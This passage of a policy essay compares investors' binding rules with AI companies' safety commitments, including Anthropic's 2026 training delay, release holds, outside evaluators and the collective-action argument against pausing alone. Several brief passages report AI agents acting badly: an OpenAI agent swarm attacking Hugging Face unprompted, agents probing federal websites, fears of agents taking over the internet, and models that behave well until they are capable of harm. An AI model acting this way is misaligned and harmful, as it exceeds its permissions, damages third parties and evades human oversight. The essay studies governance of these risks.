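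If a consultant tells trustees that their manager has exceeded its limits, the trustees can move the money within weeks. METR, by contrast, reports to the public, which can only complain. Anthropic has promised to delay a model in two situations, and failing to convince a reviewer isn't one of them. The Trust might respond to a bad review by choosing different directors, but that would be a slow and drastic remedy for a weak argument in a report.

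Reviewers also see a company only at intervals, so a report can reveal a lapse long after it began. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had been switched off for 133 million exchanges with its contractors. The lapse lasted 11 months, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but an outsider with a monthly record of which safeguards were running, like a custodian's record of a fund's holdings, would probably have caught the problem much sooner.

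A reviewer who works with several companies might also have the information about competitors that Anthropic needs to apply its promises to delay. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. A reviewer working inside all four companies could tell Anthropic whether the conditions for a delay had been met without revealing any competitor's secrets, provided that the companies agreed to this in advance.

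## Where the comparison fails

A clear trigger, an owner who approves changes and an outsider who checks the figures all help investors keep to a rule. They are worth copying only if an AI company's position is enough like an investor's. The argument from analogy is that an investor does well to adopt a binding rule in calm conditions, that an AI company resembles the investor in the ways that matter, and that it would therefore do well to adopt one too. The resemblance depends on at least five premises:

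1. Whoever decides later is more biased than whoever wrote the rule, and not much better informed.
2. Whoever adopts the rule bears the loss from breaking it.
3. People can survive their mistakes and improve the rule over many cycles.
4. Following the rule is cheap.
5. Following the rule is worthwhile whatever anyone else does.

All five premises hold fairly well for a pension fund that rebalances, but each is false or doubtful for an AI company. A false premise doesn't always count against having a rule, however.

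### What the later decision maker knows

During a crash, trustees learn little about shares that they didn't know when they wrote their IPS. The Norwegian finance ministry could compare 2008 with simulated returns going back to 1900, so it learned little from one more bad year. By contrast, people have learned most of what they know about dangerous AI models in the past few years.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models couldn't yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and Amodei compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn so much from current models that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the first RSP, written in 2023, set rules for systems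 that nobody could yet examine.

In an example with invented numbers, a judgement's score is its average squared error, which is the square of its bias plus the square of its typical random error. Trustees in calm conditions have no bias and a random error of 2, so they score 4. In a crash, they have the same random error but a bias of 3, which raises their score to 13, so they should trust the old rule. An AI company's 2023 staff, by contrast, have no bias but a random error of 6, for a score of 36. Their 2026 successors have a random error of 2 and a bias of 3, so they score 13 and should overrule the old text. They should defer to it only if their bias exceeds about 5.7.

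But the bias may well have grown along with the knowledge. Anthropic began trading on the stock market on 19 November 2026 after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Its executives now have far more to lose from a halt than the people who wrote the 2023 policy did.

New knowledge can also favour a stricter rule. Two developments in the summer of 2026 persuaded Amodei that AI companies should slow down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. A company may also learn that its old tests were poor without learning anything about who should judge the new ones. The prospect of learning more is therefore a good reason not to fix technical details years ahead, but a much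 weaker reason to leave open who makes the decision and who is told about it.

### Who bears the loss

If James and Jennifer Jensen panic and sell their shares, they lose their own money, which gives them a good reason to want a rule. An AI company's worst mistakes would mostly hurt other people.

Suppose a company would earn $5 billion by releasing a model that has a 2% chance of causing a $500 billion disaster. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the release is a bad bargain for the world. But if lawsuits and lost business would make the company bear only a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss is $1 billion, and the release looks to the company like a $4 billion gain. Precommitment can't correct this, because it ties later decisions to earlier ones, and the company would have ignored the same $9 billion in expected damage to others when it made the earlier ones.

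Executives have some personal reason to be careful, since the worst disasters would kill them and their families too, and many people joined these companies because they were worried about AI. But they share the danger with eight billion others, while a few thousand people get the profits and prestige. They may also believe the risk is lower than outsiders think.

On this point an AI company is more like a hired fund manager than like the Jensens. A fund manager is bound by a contract with the owners of the money and by a legal fiduciary duty to them. So an AI company has less motive than an investor to bind itself, but other people have more reason to bind it.

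Amodei largely agrees. His November essay proposes a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside each company. The law would also let the government block the training or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports Amodei's suggestion that a federal centre could decide when a pause is warranted. Amodei prefers this to limits on computing power because it gives a company that wants to resume an incentive to build safer technology.

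He also says that obeying such a law should not protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but thinks liability isn't enough because the incentives are misaligned. For liability alone to be enough in the example above, a court would have to make the company pay the whole $500 billion, which few companies could afford.

### Few chances to learn

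Norway's fund recovered from its 2008 losses, and the government had time to study and revise its rule, but a sufficiently bad AI disaster might leave nobody able to revise anything.

A clean record is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. If every release had a 5% chance of causing one, a company would still have about a 21% chance of making 30 releases without one (0.95³⁰). Its managers might then conclude that their procedures worked. A run of good years can also fool an investor, but the investor can consult many decades of other people's results.

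Near misses provide some of the missing experience. The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wants every frontier company to act as though the incident had been its own.

OpenAI did respond to its near misses. In August it stopped much of its model development for two weeks to strengthen its defences, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). In late September, after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites, it stopped training its latest models. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

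But people can learn this way only about dangers that first appear on a small scale. A model that behaved well until it was capable enough to succeed at something terrible would give people no smaller failures to learn from.

The lack of second chances is a reason for a stricter rule, and investors already treat ruin differently from ordinary losses. A fund that borrows heavily can fail before the market recovers, however good its average return would have been. This is why CFA Institute's sample pension trust may not borrow to invest and its sample endowment must keep a minimum in assets it can sell quickly. Clauses like these are a better model for the most serious capability thresholds than a rebalancing band, because a band deals with errors that an investor can survive and correct.

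### The cost of following the rule

On most days an IPS requires no action, and the money stays in the market, where its owner expects it to grow. When the IPS does require a trade, the trade usually costs a tiny fraction of the fund's value. A safety policy can require a company to forgo revenue. A three-month delay to a model, for example, means giving up a quarter of a year's revenue from it. Following a safety policy therefore takes much more self-control and supervision than following an IPS.

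This comparison is a little unfair to investors, who have to put money into a falling market with no guarantee of a recovery. CalPERS could hardly have afforded to rebalance in 2008. The lost revenue also overstates the cost of a delay, because the company can keep selling its existing models. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic's training delay left its current products available. Customers who wait for the new model will pay for it later, so some of that revenue is only postponed.

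OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted in September that giving more attention to safety would have a downside. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he thought the downside worth accepting to maintain confidence that US companies were developing AI responsibly. The size of that downside depends mostly on whether customers can buy something better from a competitor in the meantime.

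### Pausing when others carry on

An investor can rebalance alone, and she benefits when others behave differently, because she can buy cheap shares in a crash only if somebody is selling them. But an AI company that pauses while its competitors continue may achieve little, or even make matters worse.

A company that pauses alone lowers the total risk only if its own activity adds more risk than its rivals would add in response to its withdrawal. Suppose the company adds 3 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe and its rivals add 10. Adding the two figures is a simplification, but it is close enough here.

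| | The company continues | It pauses and *d* = 1 | It pauses and *d* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk from the company | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk from its rivals | 10 | 11 | 14 |
| Total | 13 | 11 | 14 |

The pause lowers the total by 2 points when *d* is 1 but raises it by 1 point when *d* is 4. The company behaves the same way in both cases, so it couldn't tell which case it was in from its own models alone, however well it understood them.

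Nobody has measured *d*, and the evidence about it is indirect. A company that paused could lose customers, staff and computing power to its rivals, and could also lose influence over laws and industry standards. These losses matter more if the rivals are less careful. Anthropic's policy scored highest in the comparison by Stelling and colleagues, which is some evidence that its rivals are less careful, though the comparison scored only documents.

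Amodei puts the leading US developers within a few months of one another in most cases, and their usual lead over China at a year or less, in a passage from his November essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Customers could therefore switch from Anthropic easily, which raises *d*. But rivals that close would soon build similar models whether or not Anthropic paused, so its absence might make little difference to the danger they posed.

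Rivals might also slow down in response, which could make *d* negative. If the pause lowered the risk from rivals by 2 points, the total in the example would fall from 13 to 8. There is some evidence that rivals would respond this way. When Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, Altman said that OpenAI would do the same (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing, though. Altman had also told his staff that OpenAI could pace its development alongside other companies, but that some of those companies might not agree.

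Competitors who agree to slow down together by holding back products may breach antitrust law, and Constantin reports that Amodei wants a waiver. President Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so companies can't count on the government to stop a rival that refuses to slow down.

### Anthropic's argument and its weak point

When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, it argued that less careful developers would set the pace if it stopped alone. It was in effect claiming that *d* is large.

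If every company reasons this way, the result is a collective-action problem, in which each company's best choice leaves everyone worse off. Suppose three companies each add 3 points of risk, for a total of 9. Each believes that if it paused alone, the other two would add a combined 4 points more, raising the total to 10. All three therefore carry on, though a joint pause would bring the total to 0. On these numbers, each company is right to ask for a law that stops all three while refusing to pause alone.

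RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, defends Anthropic with a similar calculation. If AI has about an 80% chance of turning out well when Anthropic builds it quickly, and only 60% when anyone else does, then Anthropic would lower the chance of a good outcome by stopping alone.

The conclusion assumes that Anthropic will finish first, which it can't ensure, and that its participation won't make everyone hurry. If it has an even chance of finishing first, carrying on gives a 70% chance of a good outcome, halfway between 80% if it does and 60% if it doesn't, so the advantage over stopping falls from 20 points to 10. If its participation also makes everyone hurry, and this lowers both figures by 10 points, carrying on gives 60%, the same as stopping.

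Amodei accepts part of this. He writes that Anthropic can pull other companies towards better practices more strongly when it leads, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". His "Race to the Top" strategy relies on competition for staff and customers. When a recruit says a safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages.

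Mowshowitz likes this tactic but doubts the strategy behind it. He argues that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He considers even Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think the first race justifies the second. He also notes that Amodei concedes a company can still raise standards from second place.

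A cautious company that keeps matching incautious ones also stops being cautious. In the table, a large *d* made sense because the company's rivals were more dangerous than it was. Suppose that each unit of business adds 3 points of risk at Anthropic and 4 at a rival. If Anthropic withdraws and the rival takes over its business, the total rises by 1 point for each unit. But if Anthropic loosens its safeguards to keep up, until its own business also adds 4 points per unit, its withdrawal would no longer raise the total, and it would have lost its reason for staying in the race.

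So the collective-action argument may justify continuing, but it can't justify every step a company takes to keep up. A company that relies on it needs to show that it remains safer than whoever would replace it. Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay are consistent with this reasoning, because *d* should be small when a company has a clear lead or when all its competitors are well protected. But Anthropic needs to know a lot about other companies to apply them, whereas an investor can rebalance using only her own account statement.

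### What Anthropic held back in autumn 2026

In the autumn, Anthropic slowed down although no general rule required it to. In a September essay, Amodei called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly, but made clear that this did not mean halting training. He committed Anthropic alone to admitting evaluators, and left limits on the rate of progress for companies and governments to coordinate.

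On 30 November he disclosed that Anthropic had gone further. Some reports merged separate measures into one. Johnson, for example, applied the six weeks to a model's release, and Nolan's headline, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026), described the training delay as a release pause. The passages that reporters and StanislavKrym quote from the essay distinguish four measures.

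| What Anthropic held back | How long the restriction lasts |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January, and longer if progress on safety and security doesn't satisfy Anthropic |
| General release of new frontier models | Until the classifiers that detect misuse reach the standard Anthropic thinks more capable models need |
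| Full internal use of one frontier model | While Anthropic continued testing it and strengthened its monitoring and controls |
| Use of each model that advances the frontier in research on improving later ones | 14 days after training, as an experiment |

The training delay concerns a model that doesn't exist yet, while the hold on releases applies to finished or nearly finished models and had already pushed back some launches. Amodei said that no incident prompted the training delay, and that Anthropic wanted time to improve its models' alignment and the security of their weights. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

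Amodei expects Anthropic's smaller-scale research, which continued, to make up "some (but far from all) of the delay", according to a footnote quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Even a complete six-week stop would have been small compared with the acceleration that METR found. A company that improves its models at 1.9 times its old pace but makes no progress for six weeks of a year still averages about 1.7 times the old pace over that year.

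The 14-day wait is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require before companies use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he described Anthropic's own version as a small first step. A company acting alone has reason to choose a shorter wait, because its rivals keep going while it waits. But the gap also shows that a voluntary measure can fall far short of what the same company thinks is needed.

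### How critics and OpenAI responded

Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next few weeks refining them anyway. In that case, the pause would be a natural gap between training runs. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a deception about such a public statement.

Johnson reports that evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. They could presumably check when the company had planned to start training and what it did with its computers instead. Outsiders would then have more than Amodei's account as evidence of the delay.

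Other critics had lost patience with Anthropic before the announcement. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, and a coalition organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters against using AI to build its own successors. This pressure may have contributed to the decision, though Amodei presented it as the company's own choice.

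OpenAI responded the same day with *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, about limits for the whole industry. They call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

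Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, read this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocked Altman for worrying about a problem he could do something about. The collective-action argument partly defends Altman, as it does Amodei, but OpenAI's limits do have a gap, because if they can rise as confidence in safety rises, how much they constrain the company depends on who judges that confidence.

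OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made a more definite proposal about a week earlier. He wanted developers to agree on a first limit, based partly on perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), and not to pass it until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) objects that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per piece. A simple comparison would therefore make Anthropic appear closer to the limit than it is. Engineers can probably correct for this, and Pachocki also proposed using other measurements. A shared limit would also deal with the main obstacle to pausing alone, provided that every leading developer accepted it and someone could verify compliance.

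### Rules against discretion

A company can hold back without a binding rule. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its general commitment to pause, yet nine months later it delayed training and held back releases. Its promise to delay when it has a clear lead probably didn't apply, since according to Amodei the leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The delay is an imperfect test of discretion because part of the policy had just come into play. Anthropic met its threshold for automated research on 10 November, and the RSP then called for work on security and alignment. Three weeks later, Amodei said the next model was being delayed mainly to improve those two areas. The policy set no date and required no delay, but it may have helped determine what the company thought it had to fix.

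One announcement should also change a doubtful reader's opinion only moderately. Suppose a company devoted to caution would make such an announcement in 80% of similar situations, and a company concerned mainly with its reputation would do so in 40%. A reader who began with even odds between the two should now think it about 67% likely that the company is devoted to caution, which is not enough to rely on for the safety of the next model.

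It is also unclear how much the decision cost Anthropic. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to Ortutay. Investors probably would not have bid them up if they had expected the delay to be ruinous, but the price could have risen for other reasons. Nolan reports rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI, and on 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that each had found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography. If the delay cost little, it was only a mild test of the company's restraint, as the brief market falls of 2020 and 2025 were for investors.

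No one can observe what Anthropic would have done under the old rule. It might have stopped earlier and for longer. Its staff might instead have argued that the safeguards were good enough, as Karnofsky feared people would when admitting otherwise had severe consequences. OpenAI's pauses in August and September don't settle the question either, because they followed incidents, and a company may stop after an embarrassment whether or not it has a rule.

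The hold on releases resembles what a good rule would require, since it lasts until a safeguard reaches a standard. But Anthropic sets that standard, can change it, and decides when the safeguard has met it. Amodei made a broader pledge in the same essay, that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That pledge takes effect only if the company's leaders change their minds, which outsiders cannot observe.

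Anthropic also limited what the training delay could achieve by announcing it after it had begun, which gave rivals no chance to offer a delay of their own in return. A public offer to wait if others did would have been riskier legally, but it might have revealed something about *d*. Anthropic's decision in January on whether its progress justifies starting should be more informative. If it waits again after a rival has released a stronger model, that will be much better evidence for discretion than the first six weeks.
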